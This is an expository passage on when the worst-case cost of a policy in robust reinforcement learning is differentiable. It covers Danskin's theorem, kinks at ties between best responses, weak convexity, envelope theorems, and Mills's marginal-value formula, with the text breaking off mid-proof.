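# When the worst-case value of a policy is differentiable: smoothness of game values in robust reinforcement learning

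## The worst-case cost of a policy and what makes it smooth

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions keep its long-run cost low. In robust reinforcement learning, the agent should also do acceptably when conditions are worse than those it trained in. The usual approach is to judge each policy, or way of behaving, by the highest cost that an opponent or an unfavourable environment could impose on it, and then look for the policy with the lowest such cost.

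Training algorithms normally search for a good policy by following the gradient, or slope, of the cost downhill. But a worst-case cost is a maximum over many possible opponents, and a maximum can have kinks where the slope jumps and no gradient exists, even when the cost against each opponent is smooth.

### Policies and their cost

The standard model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). A finite MDP has a finite set of states and a finite number A of actions. At each step the agent sees the current state s, takes an action a and incurs a cost c(s, a), and the process moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The table of these probabilities is the transition kernel. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies a cost t steps in the future by γ^t. If every cost lies between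 0 and 1, the discounted total is at most 1/(1−γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The expected cost of the policy is the expected value of this total.

A policy gradient method differentiates the expected cost with respect to the policy's parameters and takes a small step in the direction that lowers it. The parameters may be the action probabilities themselves, or unrestricted numbers that a "softmax" formula turns into probabilities. For the direct version, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, give the derivative with respect to π(a | s) as

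d(s) · Q(s, a) / (1−γ),

where d(s) is the discounted fraction of time that the agent spends in state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected cost of taking action a there and following π afterwards. An action's probability thus matters most where the action is expensive and the state is common.

A policy that is optimal for one kernel can do badly under a kernel that is almost the same. Li, Lan and Zhao (2022), in *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process*, construct an example with a single real decision. Going right has a cost of −1, which is a gain of 1. Going left starts a long chain of moves that ends in a gain worth 1.01 after discounting, so left is optimal. If each move along the chain goes wrong with probability 0.01, the agent completes 100 moves with probability of only about 0.37. The expected cost of going left then rises from −1.01 to about −0.37, which is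 worse than the unchanged cost of −1 for going right.

### Best responses and the value of a game

One way to guard against such failures is to train the agent against an adversary. In a zero-sum Markov game, both players act in every state, the costs and transitions depend on both actions, and whatever one player loses the other gains. The agent chooses a policy π to minimise the expected cost, and the adversary chooses a policy ν to maximise it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, describe this approach as a dominant paradigm in robust training. In their simulated locomotion tasks, the adversary is a second learner that disturbs the agent during training.

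It is easy to confuse three quantities here, partly because people call all of them "the value".

- J(π, ν) is the expected cost when the agent plays π and the adversary plays ν. It depends on both policies.
- Φ(π) is the maximum of J(π, ν) over all adversaries ν. It depends on the agent's policy alone. An adversary strategy that attains the maximum is a best response to π, and π is at a tie when there is more than one.
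- The value of the game is the minimum of Φ(π) over all policies π. Both players have now optimised, so for a fixed game it is a single number. It becomes a function only when somebody changes the game itself, for example its payoffs.

In a finite discounted game with randomised policies, the value does not depend on which player commits first. The lowest cost the agent can guarantee equals the highest cost the adversary can guarantee, and a pair of policies that each guarantee this value is a Nash equilibrium.

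### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is the smallest useful example. Each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails. The agent's cost is 1 if the coins match and −1 if they do not. If the agent plays heads with probability p, its expected cost is p − (1−p) = 2p − 1 when the adversary plays heads and 1 − 2p when the adversary plays tails.

| p | Cost against heads | Cost against tails | Worst-case cost Φ(p) |
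|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The two costs are straight lines in p that cross at p = 1/2, and Φ(p) is the higher of the two. Its graph is the V-shaped curve Φ(p) = |2p − 1|, with slope −2 to the left of p = 1/2 and +2 to the right. Letting the adversary randomise does not change Φ. If it plays heads with probability q, the cost is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is a straight line in p for each fixed q and never exceeds |2p − 1|.

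Φ is smallest at the kink of the V, p = 1/2, which is the only policy where it has no derivative. The adversary's only best response is tails when p < 1/2 and heads when p > 1/2, while at p = 1/2 every adversary strategy does equally well. The value of the game is 0, and the agent secures it only by playing p = 1/2.

### Nature as the adversary

The opponent can be an uncertain environment instead of another learner. In a robust MDP the transition kernel is uncertain, and the designer specifies only a set of kernels that contains it, called the uncertainty set. The worst-case cost of a policy is its cost under the least favourable kernel in the set. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explain how to treat this as a game against an opponent called nature. The game has one extra state for each state-action pair. When the agent picks action a in state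 s, the game moves with certainty to the extra state (s, a). There nature picks transition probabilities from the uncertainty set, and the next ordinary state is sampled from them. The agent incurs its usual costs in the ordinary states and none in the extra ones.

An uncertainty set is (s, a)-rectangular if nature's choice at one state-action pair does not restrict its choice at any other. It is s-rectangular if nature's choices are independent between states but may be linked between actions in the same state. If the set has neither property, even computing the worst-case cost of a given policy is NP-hard in general.

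A static adversary fixes one kernel for good, while a dynamic adversary may choose again at every visit. For (s, a)-rectangular sets this makes no difference as long as the agent's policy is stationary, meaning that it depends only on the current state. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) quotes Garud Iyengar's 2005 work for the reason, which is that a dynamic adversary's best response to a stationary policy is itself static. So Φ(π) is the maximum of J(π, P) over fixed kernels P, with the kernel in place of the adversary's policy.

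What nature can see also matters. Suilen and colleagues give an example which, restated in costs, runs as follows. The agent chooses between actions a and b, and one of the two possible outcomes costs 50 while the other costs nothing. Action a leads to the costly outcome with probability x and action b with probability 1 − x. Nature sets x anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. If nature sees the action first, it sets x = 0.9 after a and x = 0.1 after b, and the expected cost is 45 whatever the agent does. If nature has to commit without seeing the action, an agent that plays a with probability p has the worst-case cost

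Φ(p) = 25 + 20 |2p − 1|.

This is the same V shape as in matching pennies, but steeper and shifted upwards, with its minimum of 25 at the kink. If nature can see the action, the agent's best guaranteed cost rises from 25 to 45, but Φ becomes constant, so the kink disappears.

### Degrees of smoothness

Several terms describe how regular a function is, and arguments about training often turn on which of them applies.

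- A function is continuous if a small enough change in the input changes the output as little as one likes. The square root on the interval from 0 to 1 is continuous, although its slope grows without limit near 0.
- It is L-Lipschitz if the output changes by at most L times the distance moved. The function |2p − 1| is 2-Lipschitz. The square root is not Lipschitz near 0 for any L.
- It is differentiable at a point if a single linear function approximates it there, with an error that vanishes faster than the step. The function x² is differentiable everywhere, and |x| is differentiable everywhere except at 0.
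- It is ℓ-smooth if it is differentiable and its gradient changes by at most ℓ times the distance moved. The function x² is 2-smooth. The function |x| to the power 3/2 is differentiable but not ℓ-smooth near 0, because its slope changes too fast there.
- A directional derivative is the rate of change for a small step in one given direction. At 0, |x| has directional derivative 1 to the right and also 1 to the left, since it rises either way.
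- A subgradient at a point is a vector that gives a local linear lower bound, up to an error that vanishes faster than the step. At 0, every number from −1 to 1 is a subgradient of |x|, while −|x| has none.

The word "subgradient" has two uses. In convex analysis, a subgradient must give a linear lower bound on the function everywhere. Wang, Ho and Petrik (2023), in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, remark that the worst-case cost Φ has no subgradient, since it is neither convex nor concave, and this is true in the convex-analysis sense. But Φ can still have local (Fréchet) subgradients. Li and colleagues prove that, for (s, a)-rectangular robust MDPs, the policy gradient computed under any worst-case kernel is a local subgradient of Φ. They also show that Φ is differentiable except on a set of policies of measure zero.

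### Why J is smooth and Φ may not be

When the adversary's policy is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary MDP. The expected costs from each state form a vector V that solves V = c + γPV, where c and P are the average costs and transition probabilities under the two policies. The solution is V = (I − γP)⁻¹c, where the inverse exists because γ is below 1. The entries of c and P are linear in the agent's action probabilities, so each entry of V is a ratio of polynomials in those probabilities. The denominator is never zero, so V has derivatives of every order.

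For costs between 0 and 1, both Agarwal and colleagues and Wang and colleagues bound the smoothness constant by ℓ = 2γA/(1−γ)³ when the policy's probabilities are adjusted directly. The Lipschitz constant is at most √A/(1−γ)². With two actions, the bound on ℓ is 3,600 for γ = 0.9 and almost 4 million for γ = 0.99. These are upper bounds, and the constants for a given problem may be much smaller, but they explain why the theory requires small steps when the horizon is long. Agarwal and colleagues also show by example that the value of a policy need not be concave when one maximises reward, so J, which measures cost, need not be convex even though it is smooth.

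The worst-case cost Φ has the same Lipschitz constant as J, but it may not be differentiable. Wang and colleagues show that Φ is ℓ-weakly convex, meaning that adding (ℓ/2) times the squared norm of π makes it convex. Its kinks can only point downwards, like the V in matching pennies, because the maximum switches to the faster-rising cost curve where two curves cross. When the best response is unique, the derivative of Φ is the derivative of J with that response held fixed. Several best responses can produce a kink, where Danskin's theorem gives the one-sided slopes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states a short form of the theorem.

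Taking a maximum can also create traps. Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, builds one from an uncertainty set with only two kernels, linked across states. The agent makes two decisions in a row. Let x be the probability of the second option at the first decision, and let a and b be the probabilities of the first option at the next decision, in each of the two states where that decision can arise. The expected costs under the two kernels are

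(1−x)a + x(1−2b) and (1−x)b + x(1−2a).

For a given x, the lowest worst-case cost over all choices of a and b is the smaller of x and 1 − 2x. It is 0 at x = 0, rises to 1/3 at x = 1/3 and falls to −1 at x = 1. An agent at x = a = b = 0 therefore has a worst-case cost of 0, and every small change raises it, although a policy with cost −1 exists. Under the first kernel alone, the agent never reaches the state that b governs when x = 0, so it could move b from 0 to 1 without changing the cost and then raise x, with the cost falling throughout. The second kernel blocks this route because any increase in b immediately raises the cost under it. The agent is stuck at a policy where the two kernels tie, both giving a cost of exactly 0.

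### Gradient steps on the worst-case cost

The smoothness of Φ matters in training because the algorithm takes gradient steps on Φ. The method of Wang and colleagues, which is typical, finds a kernel that is worst, or nearly worst, for the current policy, differentiates J with that kernel held fixed, moves the policy a small step against the gradient, and adjusts the result so that the probabilities remain valid. If Φ were ℓ-smooth, a step size of 1/ℓ would guarantee that the cost never rises and that the gradient shrinks towards zero as the policy settles, but this guarantee fails at a kink.

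In matching pennies with p = 0.6 and a step size of 0.1, the gradient is 2, so the next policy is p = 0.4. The gradient there is −2, so the agent returns to 0.6 and keeps alternating between the two policies forever, at a worst-case cost of 0.2. With any smaller fixed step, it would still oscillate, but closer to the optimum. If the cost were (2p − 1)², which has the same minimum but no kink, the same step size would take p from 0.6 to 0.52 and then to 0.504.

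Kinks are only one possible cause of unstable training. Wu and colleagues trace much of the instability in their setting to adversaries that are too strong, which make a simulated walker repeatedly collapse into states from which it learns little.

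## Danskin's theorem when several best responses tie

Danskin's theorem gives the slope of the worst-case cost Φ in every direction, even at a kink, in terms of the adversary's best responses. We can use it to test whether a tie produces a kink, to describe the subgradients there, and to explain why the kinks point only downwards.

John Danskin first published the theorem in 1966. *The directional derivative* (Danskin, 1967), a chapter of his monograph on max-min problems and weapons allocation, lets the maximising player choose from any compact topological space, though all the book's applications use closed and bounded sets in Euclidean space. Dimitri Bertsekas extended the theorem in his 1971 doctoral thesis to convex costs that need not be differentiable. The thesis studies how to control a system when the designer knows only a set containing the uncertain quantities, a problem close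 to robust reinforcement learning.

### The theorem and its conditions

Let θ stand for the parameters of the agent's policy, which range over an open set, and let N be the set of adversary strategies. Write ∇J(θ, ν) for the gradient of the expected cost with respect to θ, with the adversary's strategy ν held fixed. The theorem has three conditions:

- N is compact, which in Euclidean space means closed and bounded;
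- J(θ, ν) is continuous in θ and ν together; and
- ∇J(θ, ν) exists and is also continuous in θ and ν together.

Under these conditions, which are essentially those in the textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), Φ has a directional derivative at every θ in every direction d, and

Φ′(θ; d) = max d · ∇J(θ, ν), where the maximum runs over all best responses ν to θ.

In matching pennies, the gradient of the cost with respect to p is 2(2q − 1) when the adversary plays heads with probability q. At p = 1/2 every q is a best response. For a step to the right, the largest value of 2(2q − 1) is 2, at q = 1. For a step to the left, the largest value of −2(2q − 1) is also 2, at q = 0. The worst-case cost therefore rises at rate 2 in both directions, which gives the two sides of the V.

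Finite discounted games meet the theorem's conditions. The adversary's stationary policies form a closed and bounded set of probability tables, and J is a ratio of polynomials, so it has continuous derivatives. The one technical difficulty is that the agent's action probabilities do not form an open set, since they cannot be negative and must sum to 1. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, get around this by observing that the formula for J still makes sense for vectors slightly outside the set of valid policies.

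### Proof

Fix a policy θ and a direction d. The proof concerns the quotient

[Φ(θ + td) − Φ(θ)] / t

as the step t shrinks to 0 from above.

To obtain a lower bound, take any best response ν* to θ and suppose that the adversary keeps playing it while the policy moves. At θ it attains the worst case, so Φ(θ) = J(θ, ν*). At θ + td another strategy may cost the agent more, so Φ(θ + td) ≥ J(θ + td, ν*). The quotient is therefore at least

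[J(θ + td, ν*) − J(θ, ν*)] / t,

which tends to d · ∇J(θ, ν*). Since this is true of every best response, no limit of the quotient can be smaller than the maximum in the theorem. Yu (2012), in *The Differentiability of the Upper Envelop*, gives a proof along these lines and notes that this half needs no structure on the adversary's set.

The upper bound does need it. Choose steps t₁, t₂, … that shrink to 0 and along which the quotient approaches its largest possible limit, S. Let νₖ be a best response to the shifted policy θ + tₖd. Then Φ(θ + tₖd) = J(θ + tₖd, νₖ), while Φ(θ) ≥ J(θ, νₖ). By the mean value theorem, the quotient is at most

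[J(θ + tₖd, νₖ) − J(θ, νₖ)] / tₖ = d · ∇J(θ + sₖd, νₖ)

for some sₖ between 0 and tₖ. Because N is compact, a subsequence of the νₖ converges to some strategy ν̄ in N. Because the gradient is jointly continuous, the right-hand side converges along that subsequence to d · ∇J(θ, ν̄), and so S ≤ d · ∇J(θ, ν̄).

We still need to check that ν̄ is a best response to θ. For any strategy ν, J(θ + tₖd, νₖ) ≥ J(θ + tₖd, ν), and letting k → ∞ gives J(θ, ν̄) ≥ J(θ, ν). So S is no larger than the maximum in the theorem. The lower and upper bounds therefore coincide, so the limit exists and equals that maximum.

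The subsequence argument proves that ν̄ exists but gives no way to compute it. *Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) gives a different proof that uses approximately best strategies throughout.

The upper bound also shows that the limits of best responses to policies slightly further in a given direction determine the slope in that direction. In matching pennies, the adversary's best response just to the right of p = 1/2 is heads, so heads gives the slope to the right.

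### Which ties produce kinks

Suppose all best responses to θ give the same gradient g. The formula then reduces to Φ′(θ; d) = d · g, which is linear in d. Since Φ is also Lipschitz near θ, it is differentiable at θ with gradient g.

Conversely, suppose Φ is differentiable at θ, and let ν* be any best response. The lower bound in the proof gives d · ∇Φ(θ) ≥ d · ∇J(θ, ν*) for every direction d. Replacing d with −d reverses the inequality, so the two gradients are equal. Φ is therefore differentiable at θ exactly when all best responses to θ give the same gradient. Both directions of the argument appear in *A class of germs arising from homogenization in traffic flow on junctions* (2023), and *Witnessing Magic (and other Quantum Resources)* (2026) states the criterion for convex payoffs.

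A unique best response is sufficient for differentiability but not necessary. Give the adversary in matching pennies a third action, "heads with the other hand", that has the same payoffs as heads. At p = 0.6 the adversary now has infinitely many best responses, because both kinds of heads and every mixture of them are optimal. All of them give the gradient 2, and Φ is still |2p − 1|, which is differentiable at 0.6. Φ can also be differentiable at a tie where two cost curves touch without crossing. If two adversary strategies have costs θ² and 2θ², they tie at θ = 0, both with gradient 0, and Φ(θ) = 2θ² is smooth.

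Ties in parts of the game that the agent currently avoids can be more troublesome. Suppose that the agent can take a safe action with a cost of 0.5, or a risky action that leads to a second state where the adversary sets the cost to 0 or 1. If the agent takes the risky action with probability p and the adversary picks the cost of 1 with probability q, then, ignoring discounting,

J(p, q) = 0.5(1 − p) + pq.

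At p = 0 the agent never reaches the second state, so every q is a best response, but the gradient is q − 0.5, which ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. Danskin's theorem gives a slope of 0.5 towards the risky action, so moving towards that action raises the worst-case cost. An algorithm that happened to use q = 0 would compute a slope of −0.5 and move the agent towards the risky action.

### Subgradients at a tie

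A vector g is a subgradient of Φ at θ, in the local sense, if d · g ≤ Φ′(θ; d) for every direction d. By Danskin's theorem this condition becomes

d · g ≤ max d · ∇J(θ, ν) for every d, with ν ranging over the best responses.

Any weighted average of the tied gradients satisfies the inequality, because an average cannot exceed the maximum. These averages form a compact convex set, the convex hull of the tied gradients. No vector g outside this set satisfies the inequality, because a plane separates g from the set, and the inequality fails in the direction d that is perpendicular to the plane and points toward g. The subdifferential of Φ at θ, which is the set of its subgradients there, is therefore exactly the convex hull of the gradients against the best responses.

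In matching pennies, the gradients of the tied best responses at p = 1/2 fill the interval from −2 to 2, which is the convex hull of −2 and 2. Each number in the interval is the slope of a line that touches the V-shaped graph at its lowest point and never rises above it.

Moving against a subgradient does not always reduce the cost, contrary to a corollary of Danskin's theorem that researchers in adversarial training have often used. At the bottom of the V-shaped cost, a step against any non-zero subgradient increases the cost.

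### Why the kinks point downwards

Suppose now that each J(·, ν) is ℓ-smooth, with the same ℓ for every adversary strategy. Then for any two policies θ and θ′

(∇J(θ, ν) − ∇J(θ′, ν)) · (θ − θ′) ≥ −ℓ‖θ − θ′‖².

Adding the quadratic (ℓ/2)‖θ‖² to J adds ℓθ to its gradient and ℓ‖θ − θ′‖² to the left-hand side, which then cannot be negative. A function on a convex set whose gradient has this property is convex. The quadratic does not depend on ν, so it passes through the maximum:

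Φ(θ) + (ℓ/2)‖θ‖² = max over ν of [J(θ, ν) + (ℓ/2)‖θ‖²].

The right-hand side is a maximum of convex functions and so is itself convex, which makes Φ ℓ-weakly convex.

The argument does not restrict how nature's choices in different states are linked, so it also covers non-rectangular uncertainty sets. Li, Kuhn and Sutter use it in that setting and remark that Φ "generically fails to be differentiable". A typical Φ does have kinks somewhere, but only on a set of measure zero, because Φ is a convex function minus a quadratic and convex functions are differentiable almost everywhere.

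Weak convexity gives a lower bound. For any subgradient g at θ and any other policy θ′,

Φ(θ′) ≥ Φ(θ) + g · (θ′ − θ) − (ℓ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖².

The usual guarantee for gradient descent with step size 1/ℓ relies on the opposite inequality, an upper bound with a plus sign in front of the quadratic, but Φ need not satisfy this bound. In matching pennies, J is linear in p for each adversary strategy, so ℓ = 0. The gradient of Φ at p = 0.6 is 2, so the upper bound would imply a cost of at most 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 at p = 0.4, but the true cost is 0.2. Convergence proofs therefore often replace Φ with a smoothed version, the Moreau envelope, which exists because Φ is weakly convex.

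### Mixed best responses

If the adversary may randomise and J is linear in mixtures of strategies, every vector in the convex hull is the gradient against some mixed best response. Suppose the adversary plays strategies ν₁, …, νₘ with probabilities w₁, …, wₘ, so that the cost is w₁J(θ, ν₁) + … + wₘJ(θ, νₘ). The gradient against this mixture is the same weighted average of the separate gradients. If every νᵢ is a best response to θ, the mixture also costs the agent Φ(θ), so it too is a best response. With n policy parameters, mixing at most n + 1 strategies is enough to produce any vector in the hull.

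In a Markov game, J is linear in this sense if the adversary draws one strategy at random before the game begins and keeps to it. J is not linear in the action probabilities of a stationary policy, which affect the game at every step. Even so, when the agent gives every action positive probability, a single stationary policy for the adversary can reproduce the gradient of the mixture. In each state, this policy averages the tied best responses, weighting each by its probability in the mixture times the fraction of time the agent spends in that state against that response. The game then visits each state as often as it does on average under the mixture. The averaged policy is also a best response, so both factors in the policy gradient formula match those of the mixture.

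The same construction works for a convex, s-rectangular uncertainty set. If nature's choices are linked across states, however, weights that differ between states may produce a kernel outside the set. Li's example of a trap with two kernels illustrates this case. The policy has three parameters, all at 0 and able only to increase. The cost gradients under the two kernels are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Their average, (1, ½, ½), is not the gradient under either kernel. Because all its entries are positive, every small change raises the average cost, and with it the worst-case cost.

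At an unconstrained minimum of Φ, the slope Φ′(θ; d) is non-negative in every direction, so the zero vector is a subgradient and belongs to the hull. Some mixture of the tied best responses therefore gives a zero gradient, even if every unmixed best response gives a non-zero one. If J is also convex in θ, a zero gradient means that θ minimises the cost against that mixture. The mixture is also a best response to θ, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Without convexity, it means only that small changes in the policy have no first-order effect against the mixture.

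In matching pennies, the gradient 2(2q − 1) is zero at q = 1/2. When the adversary plays heads half the time, the agent's expected loss is 0 for every p, so it gains nothing by moving away from p = 1/2. In the game where nature commits to a probability x between 0.1 and 0.9 without seeing the agent's action, the gradient is 50(2x − 1), which ranges from −40 to 40. It is zero at x = 0.5, where both actions lead to the high-loss outcome equally often.

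### What envelope theorems add

Economists have parallel results, called envelope theorems, which describe how the best achievable payoff changes with a parameter such as a price. Sinander (2019), in *The converse envelope theorem*, traces them from work on consumers and firms in the 1930s through Paul Samuelson and Danskin to the present. In the textbook derivation, the maximiser satisfies a first-order condition, so a small change in the maximiser has no first-order effect on the payoff and only the direct effect of the parameter remains. This requires differentiating the payoff with respect to the choice, which makes no sense if the adversary picks from a list of unrelated attacks.

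Milgrom and Segal (2002), in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets*, showed that this structure is unnecessary. Wherever the maximum is differentiable, its derivative equals the derivative of the payoff with any maximiser held fixed, whatever the choice set looks like. The reason is the lower bound from the proof above, applied in both directions. They also gave conditions under which one can recover the maximum by integration. Let the policy move along a path θ(s) from s = 0 to s = 1, and pick any best response νₛ at each point. If the slopes of J along the path are bounded, then

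Φ(θ(1)) = Φ(θ(0)) + ∫ θ′(s) · ∇J(θ(s), νₛ) ds.

The choice among tied best responses does not affect the integral. In matching pennies, moving from p = 0.25 to p = 1 changes the cost by −2 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, from 0.5 to 1, whatever the adversary plays at p = 1/2. But the formula uses only the slope along the path. If the agent changes a second parameter that does not affect the cost while p stays at 1/2, the best responses tie at every point on the path. The integral is correctly zero, but the full gradient at each point still depends on which best response the algorithm uses.

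Researchers apply the result to learned adversaries, as in a generative adversarial network, where one neural network learns to produce realistic data while an adversary learns to distinguish its output from real data. Munk, Harvey and Wood (2020), in *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training*, observe that nearly all such methods treat the gradient against the optimal adversary as the gradient of the worst-case objective. Using Milgrom and Segal's approach, they prove that this is correct for any optimal adversary wherever the worst-case objective is differentiable, so the theorem does not cover kinks.

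Satisfying the integral formula also does not mean that the adversary is playing well. Sinander gives an example, restated here with costs, in which the adversary chooses x between 0 and 1 and the cost is xt, where t runs from 0 to 1. The best response for t > 0 is x = 1. An adversary who always plays x = 0, the worst possible choice, also satisfies the formula, because the cost and the integral are both always 0. Any adversary that never changes its strategy satisfies the formula too.

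### When the adversary's set is not compact

Without compactness, a best response may not exist. Suppose the adversary in matching pennies uses a softmax policy with finite parameters, so that its probability q of heads is strictly between 0 and 1. At p = 0.6 the cost is 0.2(2q − 1), which can get arbitrarily close to 0.2 but never reaches it. Adding the two deterministic strategies makes the set compact, so a best response exists.

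More seriously, Φ can have a kink even where the best response is unique. Suppose one adversary strategy has cost 0 for every θ, and the others have cost θ − 1/n for n = 1, 2, 3, …. The supremum of these costs is Φ(θ) = max(0, θ). At θ = 0 the only best response is the first strategy, whose gradient is 0, yet the slope of Φ to the right is 1. That slope comes from the other strategies, whose costs at θ = 0 get arbitrarily close to 0 without reaching it. If the adversary also had the limiting strategy, with cost θ and gradient 1, the two strategies would tie at θ = 0 and Danskin's formula would give the correct slope.

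There are two ways to weaken the condition. Yu replaces best responses with sequences of strategies whose costs approach the worst case, and requires that the slopes of J converge at a uniform rate across strategies. In the example, the sequence n = 1, 2, 3, … then gives the missing slope of 1. *Barycentric Weak Inner-Product Gromov-Wasserstein* (2026) keeps exact best responses, but requires only that they exist for policies near θ and that, as policies approach θ, some subsequence of their best responses converges to a best response to θ. Compactness with joint continuity is a special case of this second condition.

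### When the adversary's set depends on the policy

Danskin's theorem also assumes that the adversary has the same options whatever the agent does, which can fail in practice. Suppose the agent applies a positive force θ to a motor, the adversary can add a disturbance w of up to 10% of θ, and the cost is (θ + w)². The worst disturbance is w = 0.1θ, so Φ(θ) = 1.21θ², with derivative 2.42θ. The gradient with w held fixed is 2(θ + w) = 2.2θ, which is too small because it ignores that a stronger force allows a larger disturbance.

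In this case a change of variables is enough. We can substitute w = 0.1θu and let the adversary choose u between −1 and 1, so that the set no longer depends on θ. The gradient at u = 1 is then 2.42θ, the correct value. When no such change is available, the standard tool is a Lagrange multiplier, which measures the rate at which the adversary gains as the limit loosens. Here the multiplier is 2.2θ and the limit loosens at a rate of 0.1 as θ grows, so their product is the missing 0.22θ.

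In general the multipliers only bound the slope of Φ. Bai and Ye (2023), in *Directional derivative of the value function for parametric set-constrained optimization problems*, review classical bounds by Gauvin and Dubeau, restated here for a maximum. For each best response, the lower bound uses the multipliers that give the smallest slope, and the upper bound uses those that give the largest. Each bound is then the maximum over best responses. If each best response has a single multiplier, the bounds are equal and give the exact slope. They can differ when a best response has several multipliers. For example, if an adversary can add a cost ν subject to two limits, ν ≤ θ and ν ≤ −θ, then Φ(θ) = −|θ|. At θ = 0 both limits bind, and the multipliers can be any two non-negative numbers that sum to 1. The bounds on the slope to the right are then −1 and 1, and the true slope is −1.

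This kink points upwards, which cannot happen with a fixed set and smooth costs, so weak convexity fails too. The worst-case cost can even fail to be Lipschitz. For example, if the adversary's limit is ν² ≤ θ, the worst-case cost is √θ, whose slope is infinite at θ = 0. The classical bounds do not apply at θ = 0 because they need a regularity condition on the constraints, which fails when the adversary's set shrinks to a single point in this way.

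Bai and Ye also show that one need not consider every best response. In their example, restated as a maximum, the adversary picks y with |y| ≤ 1 + x² to maximise xy, so Φ(x) = |x|(1 + x²). At x = 0, every y between −1 and 1 is a best response. But the best responses tend to 1 as x approaches 0 from the right and to −1 from the left, and these two limits alone give the right and left slopes of Φ there.

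### When the cost itself is not smooth

The condition that ∇J be continuous in θ and ν together is easy to overlook. For ν between 0 and 1, let

J(θ, ν) = max(0, ν − 2|θ − ν|).

The cost J of each strategy ν, as a function of θ, is a spike of height ν centred at θ = ν. The adversary's set is compact and J is continuous. At θ = 0 every strategy has zero cost and zero slope, so Danskin's formula would give Φ a slope of 0 there. But for θ between 0 and 1 the adversary can choose ν = θ, which gives a cost of θ, so the true slope to the right of 0 is 1. Rounding off the corners of the spikes would not help, because there would still be steep parts arbitrarily close to θ = 0. The adversary has a different attack for each nearby policy, but none that works at θ = 0. This cannot happen in finite discounted games, but it might in a simulator with contacts or thresholds.

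Costs may also have kinks in θ for each fixed adversary, for example when the policy is a neural network with piecewise linear units. The usual substitute for the gradient is Frank Clarke's generalised gradient, from the 1970s. For a Lipschitz function, it is the convex hull of all limits of gradients at points that approach the given point and where the function is differentiable. In Clarke's version of Danskin's theorem, the generalised gradients of Φ at θ lie within the hull of the limits of ∇J(θₖ, νₖ) as θₖ approaches θ and νₖ approaches a best response. In the example of the spikes, this hull is the interval from −2 to 2, which contains the slope of 1 that Danskin's formula missed. *Directional subdifferential of the value function* (2022) sharpens such estimates by considering one direction at a time, and replaces compactness with a weaker condition.

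When every J(·, ν) is convex, as in Bertsekas's extension, the convex hull of the tied strategies' generalised gradients is exactly the subdifferential of Φ, under mild continuity conditions. Otherwise the hull may contain vectors that are not generalised gradients of Φ. For example, suppose the adversary has two strategies, with costs min(0, θ) and min(0, −θ). At every θ, one of them costs 0 and the other costs 0 or less, so Φ is 0 everywhere and its only generalised gradient is 0. The strategies tie at θ = 0, where their generalised gradients form the intervals [0, 1] and [−1, 0], so the hull is [−1, 1]. Software that differentiates the first cost at θ = 0 could return 1, and the agent would then change its policy even though every policy has the same worst-case cost.

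## How the value of a game changes when the game changes

Danskin's theorem describes a strategy perturbation, in which the agent changes its policy and the rules of the game stay fixed. The rules are often uncertain too. A designer may misjudge the cost of a collision, or estimate a transition probability from too little data, and want to know how much the best guaranteed cost would change if these numbers were slightly different. Both players re-optimise when the rules change, so the relevant quantity is the value of the game. Its one-sided derivative in a given direction of change to the game is called a marginal value.

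The value of a game can vary smoothly with its costs even when the worst-case cost Φ has a kink at the agent's optimal policy. In matching pennies, suppose the cost of matching on heads rises from 1 to 1 + ε. The agent's optimal probability of heads falls from 1/2 to 2/(4 + ε), and the value rises from 0 to ε/(4 + ε). The derivative of the value at ε = 0 is 1/4 from both sides, although Φ has a kink at the optimal probability of 1/2.

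### Mills's formula

Write a one-shot game as a matrix A, with a row for each action of the adversary, a column for each action of the agent, and the agent's cost in each cell. Let val(A) be its value when both players may randomise. Attia, Oliu-Barton and Saona (2024), in *Marginal Values of a Stochastic Game*, trace the study of marginal values to a 1956 paper by the mathematician Harlan Mills. Mills showed that for any matrix B of the same size, as ε shrinks to 0 from above,

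[val(A + εB) − val(A)] / ε → max over x min over y of xᵀBy,

where x ranges over the adversary's optimal strategies in A and y over the agent's. In words, the marginal value is the value of the game B when both players may use only strategies that are optimal in A.

Only optimal strategies count here, and they are a smaller set than the best responses in Danskin's theorem. In matching pennies, heads and tails are both best responses to p = 1/2, but the adversary's only optimal strategy is to play each half the time. Each player has only one optimal strategy, so the marginal value is the average of B when both use theirs. If B is 1 in the heads-heads cell and 0 elsewhere, this average is 1/4, as above.

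One can think of the players as first playing optimally in A, then using whatever freedom remains to do well in B. *The Operator Approach to Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* describes a related derived game in these terms. Playing optimally in A takes strict priority because, in a matrix game, a player's guaranteed result worsens in proportion to the distance from the set of optimal strategies, while the gain from B is at most a constant times ε times that distance. When ε is small enough, the loss exceeds the gain.

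### Why ties on both sides give a max-min

The proof compares one player's new optimal strategy with the other player's old one. Let x(ε) be optimal for the adversary in A + εB, and let y be any optimal strategy for the agent in A. Against y, x(ε) secures a cost of at least val(A + εB) in the new game. In the old game, y holds the cost to at most val(A). Subtracting the two gives

ε · x(ε)ᵀBy ≥ val(A + εB) − val(A).

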